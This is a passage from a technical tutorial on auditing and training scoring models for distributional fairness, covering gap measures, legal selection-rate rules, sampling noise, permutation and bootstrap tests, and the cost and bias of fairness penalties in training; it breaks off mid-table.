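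When outputs have different units, one can dominate any distance between people, as a credit limit in dollars would dominate an interest rate in percentage points. Dividing each output by its range gives them similar weight, and the auditor should report that choice.

For a training penalty, W1 and energy distance are the best general choices because they fall steadily as the groups' scores move closer together. If group B's scores in Interleaved all fell by 0.005, W1 would halve to 0.005, while TV would stay at 1 and KL would stay infinite. A penalty on the mean gap would have no effect in Spread, where that gap is already zero. KS reflects only the threshold where the gap is largest, so a small training step may close the gap there but leave the gaps at other thresholds unchanged.

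*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* criticises an earlier training penalty because a small value does not guarantee a small disparity. Developers should therefore check the finished model with the measure that fits the model's use, even if they used a different one in training.

### Figures to report together

Four figures cover most uses of a single score:

- each group's selection rate at every threshold in use or under consideration, including the highest thresholds if places are scarce
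- the mean gap, with its direction
- W1
- KS, with the threshold at which it occurs

All four measures come from the same sorted list of scores, so reporting them together takes little extra work, and they are more informative in combination. A W1 above the mean gap, as in Spread, is a sign that the advantage passes from one group to the other along the scale. A KS much larger than W1 means that the gap is wide over only part of the scale. In Top only, KS is more than three times W1, and the selection rates at 0.9 show which applicants lose out.

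TV is worth reporting only if someone might select people whose scores fall within a band. KL and MMD add little to an audit of one score, because KL is often infinite and MMD depends on the choice of bandwidth.

With more than two groups, Ye and colleagues take the largest Wasserstein distance between any pair. An auditor can do the same with the other measures but should name the pair, since it may differ from one measure to the next. Published results are hard to compare because papers score unfairness differently. Fukuchi and Sakuma, for example, use the largest W2 distance and note that earlier theoretical papers on the same problem scored it in other ways.

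Overall figures can also hide gaps between groups within parts of the population. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* gives an example in which a lender approves 50% of men and 50% of women. Among people with high incomes, it approves 80% of men and 60% of women. The rates are 60% and 40% for medium incomes, and 40% and 20% for low incomes. The overall rates match because 60% of the women have high incomes, compared with 10% of the men.

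An auditor who wants one figure for such a case can measure the gap at each income level and take a weighted average. Here the gap is 20 percentage points at every level, so the weights make no difference. When the gaps vary, weighting levels by their number of applicants can give a different average from weighting them equally, so the auditor should also report the gap at each level.

### When a rule prescribes the measure

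Sometimes a law or regulation specifies the measure. The auditor then has to calculate it as written, even if another measure better suits how the score is used, but can report other figures alongside it.

The best-known example is the US four-fifths rule, part of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is therefore a test of threshold parity, expressed as a ratio.

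The four-fifths figure is only a guide. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. For example, the employer in the first section accepted four of five men and two of five women. If it had drawn six of the ten names at random, a gap at least this large would have occurred 52% of the time.

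The guidelines usually apply the four-fifths test to the whole selection process. If the final selection rates show no adverse impact, agencies do not normally expect an employer to examine each component. A scoring model could fail the test at the first stage and go unexamined if later interviews brought the final selection rates close enough to pass. Under the guidelines, evidence that justifies using a selection test with a pass mark may also not be enough to justify ranking candidates by their scores on it.

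The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) addressed how that law applies to selection tools that use artificial intelligence.

The rule's future is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional, while acknowledging that they were still in effect. The office argued that liability based on unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion does not have the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

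Agencies have begun to act on it. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* gives July 31 as the effective date and calls the practical impact on private employers limited.

The EEOC's own withdrawal matters more to private employers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the commission's hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that no final rule had yet appeared. The EEOC said its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The Labor Department's copy, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines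 on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978), was still in place on June 16, 2026. Anyone planning to rely on the four-fifths rule should check its current status with the relevant agency.

Comparisons of selection rates would still matter legally without the guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. It also holds that a plaintiff must show that a particular practice caused the disparity. On that view, an auditor would need to measure the gap that the scoring model produces as well as the gap in final hiring decisions.

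New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. Under the rules the city adopted in 2023, the measure depends on the tool's output. If the tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If it gives scores, the auditor does the same with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law requires employers to publish the results but sets no minimum ratio.

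The scoring rate therefore tests threshold parity at the median, which may not be a threshold any employer uses. With groups of equal size, the ratio is 0.67 for Shift and exactly 1 for the other three patterns. A tool with the Top only pattern would get a perfect audit result, even if an employer with few places then hired only from group A.

In September 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator published a draft testing rule for life insurers. Under the draft, insurers would estimate applicants' race and ethnicity, then compare approval rates and average premiums between groups, after adjusting for certain permitted factors. Statistically significant differences of at least 5 percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in premiums per $1,000 of cover, would lead to further tests.

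| Rule | Comparison | Version of parity |
|---|---|---|
| US four-fifths rule | ratio of selection rates | threshold parity |
| New York City, tools that select | ratio of selection rates | threshold parity |
| New York City, tools that score | ratio of shares above the median | threshold parity at the median |
| Colorado draft, approvals | difference in approval rates | threshold parity, after adjustment |
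| Colorado draft, premiums | percentage difference in averages | mean parity, after adjustment |

None of these rules tests for distributional parity. An insurer whose premiums followed the Spread pattern would pass the comparison of averages in the Colorado draft, even though the highest premiums in group B were a third above the highest in group A.

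## Estimating the gap from a sample

An auditor usually has scores for only a sample of the people the model will score. Distances calculated from a sample are too high on average. With small groups, a model that satisfies distributional parity exactly can appear to have a large gap.

### Why sample distances are too high

The simplest estimate of a distance is the plug-in estimate, which treats the sampled scores as each group's whole distribution. Rychener and colleagues proved that, for any integral probability metric, the plug-in estimate is on average at least as large as the true distance. If the two groups have identical distributions and people's scores vary, the average estimate is strictly larger than the true distance.

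This happens because these metrics take the largest difference over a family of test functions. For any one function, the difference between the sample averages is correct on average. But the plug-in estimate uses whichever function shows the largest difference in that sample, which may have arisen by chance.

Suppose everyone in both groups scores 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, and an auditor samples two people from each group. The two samples contain the same number of high scores with probability 3/8, differ by one with probability 1/2, and differ by two with probability 1/8. KS is 0, 0.5 or 1 in these cases. It averages 0.375 and W1 averages 0.075, although both true distances are zero. The signed difference between the groups' sample means averages zero, because each group is equally likely to have the higher mean.

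MMD² and energy distance are simple to correct. Their plug-in formulas compare each person with themselves as well as with others, which makes each group look more uniform than it is. Rychener and colleagues' estimator of MMD² leaves out these self-comparisons and is correct on average. The same change reduces the eight applicants' energy distance from 0.2375 to 0.083. A corrected estimate can be negative, and the auditor should report it unchanged, because rounding it up to zero would bring back some of the bias. The correction does not work for W1 or KS, which are not averages over pairs of people.

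### Noise floors

A measure's noise floor is the gap it reports, on average, when two samples come from the same distribution. It depends on the sample sizes n and m through

r = √(1/n + 1/m).

At a threshold that a share p of both groups reaches, the difference between the sample selection rates is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of r√(p(1 − p)). The average absolute difference is about 0.80 times that standard deviation. W1 averages these gaps over all thresholds, so for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 its noise floor is about 0.313r. For KS, the classical theory of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a noise floor of about 0.869r in large samples and a 5% critical value of about 1.36r, which KS exceeds by chance one time in twenty.

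| Measure | 100 and 100 people | 200 and 10,000 | 10,000 and 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Threshold gap at 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| W1 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| KS | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| KS, 5% critical value | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.019 |

The KS figures apply to any continuous distribution, because KS depends only on the order of the scores. The other figures assume evenly spread scores. If everyone scored between 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the noise floor for W1 would be a fifth as high.

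The size of the smaller group largely determines the noise. With 200 people in one group, increasing the other from 10,000 to a million would lower the KS noise floor only from 0.062 to 0.061.

With 100 people per group, sampling noise can hide a serious disparity. In the previous section's "Top only" pattern, an employer with few places would hire only from group A, yet W1 is 0.015 and KS is 0.05. Both are well below the average values for samples of 100 people from each of two identical groups.

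Subtracting the noise floor from the estimate does not reliably correct it, because the bias shrinks as the true gap grows. In the Shift pattern, group B is ahead at every threshold, so chance rarely reverses the gap. With 100 people per group, the sample W1 would average almost exactly the true 0.1, and subtracting the noise floor of 0.044 would nearly halve it.

### A procedure for an audit

The following steps work for any of the measures. The sample should exclude people in the model's training data, since a model trained to reduce the gap may reduce it less for new people.

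1. Calculate the gap and record the number of people in each group.
2. Pool all the scores, shuffle the group labels while keeping the group sizes the same, and recalculate the gap. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The average of the shuffled gaps estimates the noise floor.
3. Find the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one, counting the original labels as one of the shuffles. This is the p-value for exact parity.
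4. Draw bootstrap samples, which resample each group with replacement at its original size, and use them to calculate an interval for the true gap.
5. Report the gap, the noise floor, the p-value, the interval and the group sizes together.

Shuffling works because, under exact parity, a score carries no information about group membership, so every assignment of labels is equally likely. This assumes that people are sampled independently. If one person submitted several applications, all of them should get the same label in each shuffle.

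The eight applicants can be split into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so we can list every shuffle. KS averages 0.507 across the 70 splits, which puts the observed 0.5 slightly below the noise floor, and it is at least 0.5 in 54 of them. W1 averages 0.194 and is at least the observed 0.275 in 14 of the 70 splits, giving a p-value of 0.2. If these applicants were a sample from a larger pool, they would provide little evidence that the model violates distributional parity.

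Bootstrap resampling adds a second round of noise, which inflates W1. If two groups of 100 are drawn from the same uniform distribution, W1 averages 0.044 in the original samples and about 0.063 in the bootstrap samples. An interval made from the middle 95% of the bootstrap distances would therefore be too high, and under exact parity it would almost never include zero.

A better method is to bootstrap the error. The auditor plots the difference between the two groups' cumulative distributions for the original sample and for each bootstrap sample. For KS, the error is the largest vertical distance between the original curve and the bootstrap curve. For W1, it is the area between them. If 95% of these errors are below c, the 95% interval is the observed gap plus or minus c, with any negative lower limit set to zero. With two groups of 100 and similar distributions, c is about 0.19 for KS,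 so an observed KS of 0.25 gives an interval from 0.06 to 0.44.

### Exact parity and acceptable gaps

A test of exact parity checks whether the gap could be zero, which is rarely what an auditor needs to know. With 100,000 people per group, a KS of 0.01 is statistically significant, although no threshold would produce selection rates more than about one percentage point apart. With 100 per group, the same test would usually miss a true KS of 0.1, so a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was small.

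An auditor who can accept a gap of up to ε should compare the interval with ε. If the lower limit is above ε, the data show that the gap is too large. If the upper limit is below ε, they show that it is acceptable. Otherwise, the sample is too small to decide.

Showing that a gap is acceptable takes a lot of data. Even if the true gap is zero, each group needs about 4,000 people for a typical sample to give an upper limit on KS below 0.05. About 1,200 people per group are enough to get the same limit on the selection-rate gap at one threshold near the median.

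Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly argues against comparing a single estimate with a fixed limit such as the four-fifths rule. Fixed limits often raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara instead uses Bayesian inference for small groups and, for large ones, a Wald test, which divides the estimated gap by its standard error. Ferrara also identifies a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for the data to reject fairness.

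### How quickly the noise falls

The noise in W1 and KS is proportional to 1/√n when n people are sampled from each group, so halving it takes four times as many people. Other measures can require far larger samples.

| Measure | Noise in proportion to | Increase in sample needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| W1 and KS, one score | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| MMD, any number of outputs | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
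| W1, five outputs | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| TV from estimated densities, one score | n^(−2/5) | about 5.7 times |
| TV directly from continuous scores | does not fall | impossible |

With d ≥ 3 continuous outputs, the noise in W1 generally falls as n^(−1/d). When d is large, even the closest match in the other sample is often far away, so scores have to move a long way to match. MMD avoids this problem because, with a Gaussian kernel, the average plug-in MMD² between two samples of sizes n and m from the same distribution is at most 1/n + 1/m for any d. MMD can still miss a real gap, because a badly chosen bandwidth can make the true MMD small too.

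Han and colleagues wanted both ABCC (equal to W1) and ABPC (twice TV) to be practical to estimate from limited data, but ABPC needs more data because it is based on densities. The table's rate for TV assumes smooth densities and a well-chosen bandwidth.

Binning scores makes KL and TV easier to calculate, but the estimates still tend to be well above zero even when the two groups have the same distribution. With k bins that each contain a reasonable number of people, KL between two samples from the same distribution averages about (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m)/2 nats. For ten equally likely bins and 100 people per group, that is 0.09 nats, 18 times the 0.005 needed to guarantee that no threshold gap exceeds 5 percentage points. In the same setting, TV averages about 0.17 and mutual information about 0.02 nats. Fewer bins would reduce the noise but hide differences within each bin.

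### Wasserstein projection tests

Projection tests measure how far the data would have to move for the model to be fair. The test statistic is the smallest squared Wasserstein distance between the sample and any set of data on which the model meets the fairness criterion. Moving the data can change people's features but not their group.

Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, developed such a test for models that predict a number. Despite its name, it does not test for distributional parity. It checks whether the groups have equal average predictions or equal average errors. For a linear regression and the equal-mean criterion, their formula simplifies to

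T = π(1 − π) × (mean gap)² / ‖ρ‖²,

where π is one group's share of the sample and ‖ρ‖ is the length of the vector of regression coefficients. The test is therefore a rescaled test of the mean gap, and T would be zero for scores like those of the eight applicants.

In simulations with linear regression, Li and colleagues compared their projection test with a permutation test. The permutation test detected unfairness slightly more often when the sample or the effect was small, but both tests detected it every time once the sample exceeded 130 people or the standardised effect exceeded 0.8. The projection test took an average of 2.66 seconds per experiment, compared with 35.92 seconds for the permutation test.

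The projection test also gave fewer false alarms, but this is less of an advantage than it appears. A permutation test at the 5% level is designed to give false alarms about 5% of the time, so a test with a lower rate is stricter than its stated level. This may explain why the projection test missed more real differences in small samples.

Li and colleagues also tested six models that predicted Portuguese students' final grades on a scale from 0 to 20. For Portuguese-language grades, the difference between girls' and boys' average predictions was statistically significant for every model, but never exceeded 0.38 points. One model had a significant difference of only 0.07 points (p = 0.01), while a difference of 0.17 points in another model's maths predictions was not significant (p = 0.08). A school would learn more from the size of these gaps than from their p-values.

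Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Utility Trade-off via Wasserstein Projection*, test for parity within a tolerance instead of exact parity. Their null hypothesis is that W1 is at most ε and the policy's expected benefit is at least r. The test can reject because either condition fails, so a rejection is not necessarily evidence of unfairness.

In Chen and colleagues' pricing simulation, x is a customer's click rate, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Young customers get a particular offer with probability θx and older customers with probability (1 − θ)x. W1 between the two sets of probabilities is θ − 0.5, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.4 for the values of θ they tried. As expected, more policies passed the fairness test when they raised ε, and the test statistic rose when they required a higher benefit. They acknowledge that their critical values may be conservative.

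The test has a more serious limitation for demographic parity. Chen and colleagues' condition applies both groups' policies to the same distribution of features. This makes no difference in the simulation, because click rates have one distribution for everyone. But if a lender uses the same formula for both groups and one group has lower incomes, the two policies are identical and the model passes the fairness condition, even if the groups' actual scores are far apart. An auditor who wants to test distributional parity should compare the scores of each group's own members.

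### Classifier two-sample tests

Another approach is to train a classifier to guess each person's group from their score. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) measures the classifier's success by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with ties counting as one half. Under exact parity, score and group are independent, so no classifier can do better than chance on new people, and the AUC is 0.5. Mougan Navarro tests whether the AUC is 0.5 with the Brunner-Munzel test, which compares two groups' rankings without assuming that their distributions have the same shape.

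To measure the test's power, Mougan Navarro simulated two groups with normally distributed features and different means, running the simulation 1,000 times for each size of difference. The test detected differences more often than a test based on the classifier's accuracy and a test based on a normal approximation for the AUC. Its advantage was larger when one group made up 20% of the sample.

A low AUC can mean that the classifier is poor, not that the groups are alike. A logistic regression with a single score as its input can only rank people in the order of their scores or the reverse. For distributions like those of the eight applicants, its AUC would be 0.5, because each member of group A scores higher than half of group B and lower than the other half. A decision tree could separate the groups perfectly by treating middling scores differently from extreme ones. But flexible classifiers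 are not always better. When Mougan Navarro used classifiers to guess people's race from explanations of one model's predictions, the AUC was 0.63 with a decision tree and 0.82 with logistic regression.

Mougan Navarro also compared the AUC, KS and W1 for the scores of models that predicted income, employment, commuting time and moves between homes from US census data. The comparison table labels its KS column as p-values, but the numbers are almost certainly KS distances:

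- They rise with W1, from 0.016 where W1 is 0.006 to 0.338 where W1 is 0.256. P-values would fall as the gap grew.
- They are at least as large as W1 in every row but one, as KS must be for scores between 0 and 1. The exception is 0.0144 beside a W1 of 0.145, apparently a misprint for 0.144.
- Mougan Navarro counts values below 0.05 as no violation. A p-value below 0.05 would normally be evidence of a violation.

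Ferrara reprints the table with the same label. If the numbers are distances, the 0.05 cut-off is a tolerance chosen by the analyst, not a significance level. The table also omits the group sizes, which readers need to tell whether a value near the cut-off is distinguishable from noise.

### More than two groups

With several groups, an auditor has to combine many comparisons into one figure. The most common choices are the largest gap between any pair, the average gap over all pairs, and each group's distance to a common distribution. Suppose there are three groups of equal size, and everyone scores 0.4 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 0.6 in the third. The largest W1 between any pair is 0.2, and the average over all pairs is 0.133. The W1 between each group and the whole population is 0.1, 0.067 and 0.1.

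The largest gap guarantees that no pair is further apart. But it also grows with the number of groups, because each new group adds more chances for a large difference to arise from noise. If every group has 100 people and a true selection rate of 50%, the largest gap in selection rates averages:

| Number of groups | Pairs | Average largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.116 |
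| 10 | 45 | 0.154 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.187 |

The average gap over all pairs would stay at 0.056 regardless of the number of groups. But it can also hide one badly treated group, particularly if the auditor weights groups by size. Comparing each group with a common distribution needs fewer calculations, and the largest gap between any pair is at most twice the largest distance to that distribution. However, if the common distribution is that of the whole population, a large majority group will always appear close to it, because that group makes up most of the population. Comparing each group with everyone outside it avoids this problem.

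The auditor can find the noise floor for the largest gap by repeatedly shuffling the labels across all groups at once and recording the largest gap each time. A p-value computed from these shuffles also accounts for the number of comparisons. When group sizes differ, the smallest groups tend to produce the largest gaps by chance, so dividing each pair's gap by that pair's noise floor before choosing the largest makes the comparison fairer.

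The problem is worst for intersectional groups, such as older women of a particular ethnicity, because each additional characteristic makes the groups smaller and more numerous. Having more groups also makes it harder to train a fair model. Fukuchi and Sakuma proved that, in their linear model, the lowest achievable squared error of a fair regression grows in proportion to dM/n, where d is the number of features, M the number of groups and n the total sample size. Doubling the number of groups therefore requires about twice as much data for the same accuracy.

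### When the population changes

The intervals above describe the population the sample came from. They do not cover later applicants if, for example, a recession lowers incomes in one group more than in another.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, measured how much fairness results vary between random samples from the same dataset. They drew 1,000 people at random from each of eight datasets and repeated this 10,000 times. In one version they trained a new classifier on each sample, and in the other they trained one classifier and recalculated its fairness on each sample. The results varied widely in both, particularly on a dataset of applications for home equity credit.

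They then proposed reporting the largest gap over all populations within a Wasserstein distance δ of the sample. People's features may change, but their group and true outcome stay fixed. In the simplest version, no person's features may move by more than δ, so decisions can change only for people close to the decision boundary. Suppose the bank's threshold is 0.5 and each of the eight applicants' scores may change by up to 0.06. The gap in selection rates starts at zero but could rise to 0.25 if the applicant in group A with a score of 0.45 moved above the threshold. If scores could change by 0.11, all of group A could qualify and the gap could reach 0.5.

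Small groups are again the hardest to protect. For their simple upper limit, Ehyaei and colleagues divide the share of all people within δ of the boundary by the smaller group's share of the population, then add the result to the observed gap. If 1% of people are that close and the smaller group is 5% of the population, the limit is 20 percentage points above the observed gap.

Ehyaei and colleagues proved that, in a large enough sample, the worst-case gap is very likely to be at least as large as the population's true gap. This was usually true in an experiment with 10,000 classifiers trained on the home equity data. However, the necessary sample size depends on constants that the theorem does not specify, and an auditor still has to decide how large a change is plausible. The method also covers only yes-or-no decisions.

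By the triangle inequality, if each group's score distribution moves by a W1 of at most δ, the W1 between the groups rises by at most 2δ. For a model with a true W1 of 0.05, the W1 would therefore be at most 0.07 if neither group's distribution moved by more than 0.01. KS has no such limit when many people score close together.

An auditor can estimate δ by comparing each group's scores in the original audit with its scores a few months later. The noise floor applies to this comparison too, so a small group's score distribution may appear to have changed when it has not.

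## Computing the gap and training against it

Measuring the gap in a single score takes little computation, even for millions of people. It takes more when a model has several outputs, or when a developer uses the gap as a training penalty and has to recalculate it thousands of times.

### The cost of one evaluation

The mean gap and the threshold gap need one pass through the data. W1, W2, KS and energy distance also require sorting the scores. Sorting N scores takes about N log₂ N comparisons, or 20 million for a million people, which a laptop can do in under a second.

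After the sort, the auditor can compute several measures in a single pass up the list, keeping a running difference D between the two cumulative distributions. Each member of group A adds 1/n to D and each member of group B subtracts 1/m, where n and m are the group sizes. The auditor reads D only after counting everyone with the same score. KS is the largest absolute value of D. To get W1, the auditor multiplies |D| at each score by the distance to the next score and adds up the results. Energy distance is twice the same sum with D² in place of |D|.

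Shuffling the group labels does not change the order of the scores, so an audit with 1,000 shuffles needs only one sort, followed by one pass over the sorted scores for each shuffle.

MMD with a general kernel compares every pair of people, about 500 billion pairs for a million people. TV and KL require a density estimate, usually at each point of a grid. With several outputs, people can't be sorted into a single order, so computing a Wasserstein distance requires solving a transport problem with one unknown for every pair of people from different groups. The running time of standard exact methods grows roughly with the cube of the group size.

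### Sinkhorn, sliced and random-feature approximations

Sinkhorn's method replaces the exact transport plan with a blurred one that spreads each person's share over several targets. The amount that moves from person i in group A to person j in group B has the form

aᵢ · exp(−cᵢⱼ / ε) · bⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is the distance between them and ε controls the blur. The algorithm adjusts the multipliers aᵢ until everyone in group A sends out the right amount, then adjusts the bⱼ until everyone in group B receives the right amount, and repeats until both conditions hold. Each round takes one operation per pair of people.

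The blur produces a nonzero gap even when the groups are identical. Suppose each group has one person who scores 0.4 and one who scores 0.6. With ε = 0.1, the blurred plan moves about 12% of the mass between 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a gap of 0.024. At ε = 0.02 the gap is about 0.00001, but a smaller ε generally needs more rounds. The Sinkhorn divergence removes this error for identical groups by subtracting half of the blurred gap between each group and itself.

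Sliced Wasserstein distance projects everyone's outputs onto a line in a random direction, calculates the one-dimensional distance by sorting, and averages the result over many directions. In the earlier example with credit limits and interest rates, half of group A is at (1, 1) and half at (0, 0), while half of group B is at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). The two groups have identical projections onto either axis, but along the diagonal the W1 is 0.71. The average over all directions is 0.37, while the full W1 is 1 because everyone has to move by 1. The sliced distance is never larger than the full one, since projecting two points onto a line cannot move them further apart.

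Random features speed up MMD by sampling some of the frequencies that make up MMD² instead of comparing pairs of people. Each frequency w contributes the squared difference between the groups' averages of cos(ws) plus the squared difference between their averages of sin(ws), where s is the score. With a Gaussian kernel, an analyst can draw a few hundred frequencies at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ and average their contributions. These contributions vary widely. For the eight applicants and a bandwidth of 0.1, a frequency of 2 gives 0.05 and a frequency of 10 gives 2.34, while the average over all frequencies is the exact MMD² of 0.997. A fixed, finite set of frequencies can also miss some differences between distributions, so it is safer to draw new ones at each training step.

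The table gives the rough number of basic operations for two groups of 5,000 people.

| Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Mean gap or threshold gap | 10,000 |
| W1, KS or energy distance, one score | 130,000 |
| MMD with 500 random frequencies | 5 million |
| TV or KL, densities on a grid of 1,000 points | 10 million |
| Sliced Wasserstein, 100 directions | 13 million |
| MMD, all pairs | 50 million |
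| Sinkhorn, 100 rounds | 2.5 billion |
| Exact Wasserstein, several outputs | over 100 billion |

A computer can do any of these calculations once, but training may require tens of thousands of evaluations, each with a gradient. The calculations in the more computationally demanding rows then become impractical.

### Gradients of the gap

KS, like a threshold gap, has no useful gradient, because a small change to the model usually leaves the order of the scores, and therefore KS, unchanged.

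W1 and W2 do have useful gradients. After sorting, each score has a partner at the same rank in the other group, and the gradient pulls the two together. For groups of equal size m, Le (2026), in *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives*, gives the gradient of half the squared W2 as

(1/m) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)(∇aᵢ − ∇bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th lowest scores in the two groups and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. For the eight applicants, a training step tends to lower the two lower scores in group A and raise the two higher ones, with the opposite changes in group B. For groups of different sizes, Le's formula has at most n + m terms.

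Jiang and colleagues penalised W1 in logistic regression by solving a transport problem over all pairs and using the optimal plan as the gradient with respect to the distances. For a single score, sorting finds the same plan with far less computation. Huang and colleagues derived an explicit gradient for a Sinkhorn approximation and used it to train a transformation of the model's inputs without changing the model, which helps if retraining would take too much computation. This still requires the model's gradients with respect to its inputs.

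The gradient of W1 uses only the sign of each difference, which can cause trouble when the groups nearly agree. Le proved that, with a squared transport penalty and a smooth model, the points where training on a sample can settle approach those for the whole population as the sample grows. The theorem doesn't cover W1 or models that use ReLU, a common neural network component that returns max(x, 0).

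The same paper gives an artificial example in which training to reduce a sample's W1 can stop too early. In two distributions, three quarters of the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest form a cluster that is 2 units higher in one distribution than in the other. A parameter θ moves the higher cluster by θ, but moves the lower values in the same distribution by max(θ, 0). The true W1 keeps falling as θ drops below zero, so training should continue past zero. But in about one in three large samples, chance differences between the lower values create a false minimum just above zero, where training can stop. Collecting more data does not make this less likely. The example does not show how often the problem arises in practice, but it is a reason to prefer W2 or energy distance as a penalty.

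### Why the problem is not convex

An objective is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum is then a global one, which makes training much easier. Training for distributional parity is generally not a convex problem, even for linear models.

Averaging two models that satisfy distributional parity can produce one that violates it. Suppose a model has two features, x₁ and x₂. Half of group A has the values (1, 1) and half has (0, 0), while half of group B has (1, 0) and half has (0, 1). If the score is either x₁ or x₂ alone, half of each group scores 1 and half scores 0, so distributional parity holds. But if the score is the average of x₁ and x₂, group A has scores of 0 and 1 while everyone in group B scores 0.5, and W1 is 0.5. Mean parity doesn't have this problem, because the gap in means of a linear model is the absolute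 value of a linear function of its weights. In this example, the gap is zero for every choice of weights.

Ye and colleagues proved that minimising the largest Wasserstein distance between groups is strongly NP-hard, even when people's utilities are linear in the decision and there is no limit on the loss of efficiency. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, and the algorithms they designed came close to the optimum in their experiments.

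Most developers settle for a local minimum. Rychener and colleagues note that a squared MMD penalty is a sum of convex and concave functions even for a linear model. They see this as a minor concern for neural networks, whose training is already non-convex.

### How small batches bias the penalty

Large models usually learn from small random batches instead of the whole dataset. This works for prediction error because the error in a batch equals, on average, the error in the full data. It does not work for a plug-in estimate of the gap, which is too high on average in a small batch, just as it is in an audit of a small sample.

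In training, the bias does more than inflate a number. For energy distance, the average excess is

E|S − S′| / n + E|T − T′| / m,

where n and m are the numbers of people from each group in the batch, S and S′ are independent scores from group A, and T and T′ are independent scores from group B. The excess grows with the spread of scores within each group. A model can therefore reduce its penalty by giving everyone similar scores, even when the groups' distributions are already equal. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the excess is 0.33 with two people from each group and 0.027 with 25 from each.

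Rychener and colleagues removed this bias for any squared MMD, and therefore also for energy distance. For data that arrive as a stream, their method has five steps:

1. Choose a target batch size. Keep adding people until the batch reaches it and contains at least two members of each group.
2. In each group, average the similarity k(x, y) over all pairs of different people.
3. Average the similarity over all pairs with one person from each group.
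4. Add the two within-group averages and subtract twice the between-group average to get the corrected MMD².
5. Calculate the batch's prediction error with adjusted weights, add the estimate from step 4 multiplied by the penalty's strength, and take the gradient of the total.

Step 2 needs two people from each group because one person cannot form a pair, so the batch must sometimes grow beyond its target. If a group makes up 1% of the population, finding two of its members requires sampling 200 people on average.

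The adjusted weights in step 5 correct a second bias, which the batch rule creates. When a batch of N people exceeds its target, the last person always belongs to the group that was short of members, so an ordinary average would give that group too much weight. The correction gives each of that group's two members half the weight of any other person, so together they count as one person in a batch of N − 1.

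There are 36 ways to draw a batch of two applicants from each group of the eight applicants. Over these batches, the uncorrected energy distance averages 0.392. The corrected estimate, which leaves out self-comparisons, averages 0.083, exactly its value for all eight applicants. The corrected estimate can be negative for a single batch. For example, it is −0.2 for a batch with scores of 0.40 and 0.60 from group A and 0.10 and 0.90 from group B.

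Rychener and colleagues proved that the resulting gradient is unbiased under mild conditions on the error function and the kernel. With suitable step sizes, training then converges, in expectation, to a point where the gradient of the true objective is zero, though this point may not be the best solution.

If the whole dataset is available in advance, the developer can draw a fixed number of people from each group for every batch, in proportion to the group's size. The batch then never has to grow, and the prediction error needs no special weights.

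Rychener and colleagues tested the correction in two experiments. In the first, a small neural network learned from a stream of artificial data whose pattern changed after every 2,000 people. With batches of four, the uncorrected version stopped improving after about 500 people. With batches of 50, it learned more slowly but was still improving after 4,000. The corrected version did best with the smaller batches, so it did not have to learn more slowly to get better results.

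The second experiment used the Drug dataset to train a model that predicts whether a person has ever used heroin, with groups defined by race. Without a penalty, accuracy was at least 80% and KS was about 0.2 at every batch size. An uncorrected penalty reduced KS, but the results depended strongly on the batch size. With the correction, accuracy stayed high and KS stayed low at every batch size.

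The correction does not work for W1 or W2, so a developer who wants a Wasserstein penalty needs large batches. Sorting makes these batches computationally practical for a single score.

### Training times

Rychener and colleagues also compared training times in a paper first posted in May 2022. They trained neural networks with one hidden layer of 16 units on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-10700 processor and 32 GB of memory. One method used their corrected energy distance penalty and another a Sinkhorn penalty.

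To compare quality, they varied the strength of each penalty and plotted accuracy against KS on test data. The trade-off score in the table is the area under this curve, where 1 would mean perfect accuracy with no unfairness. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Records | Energy distance, seconds | Sinkhorn, seconds | Trade-off score, energy distance | Trade-off score, Sinkhorn |
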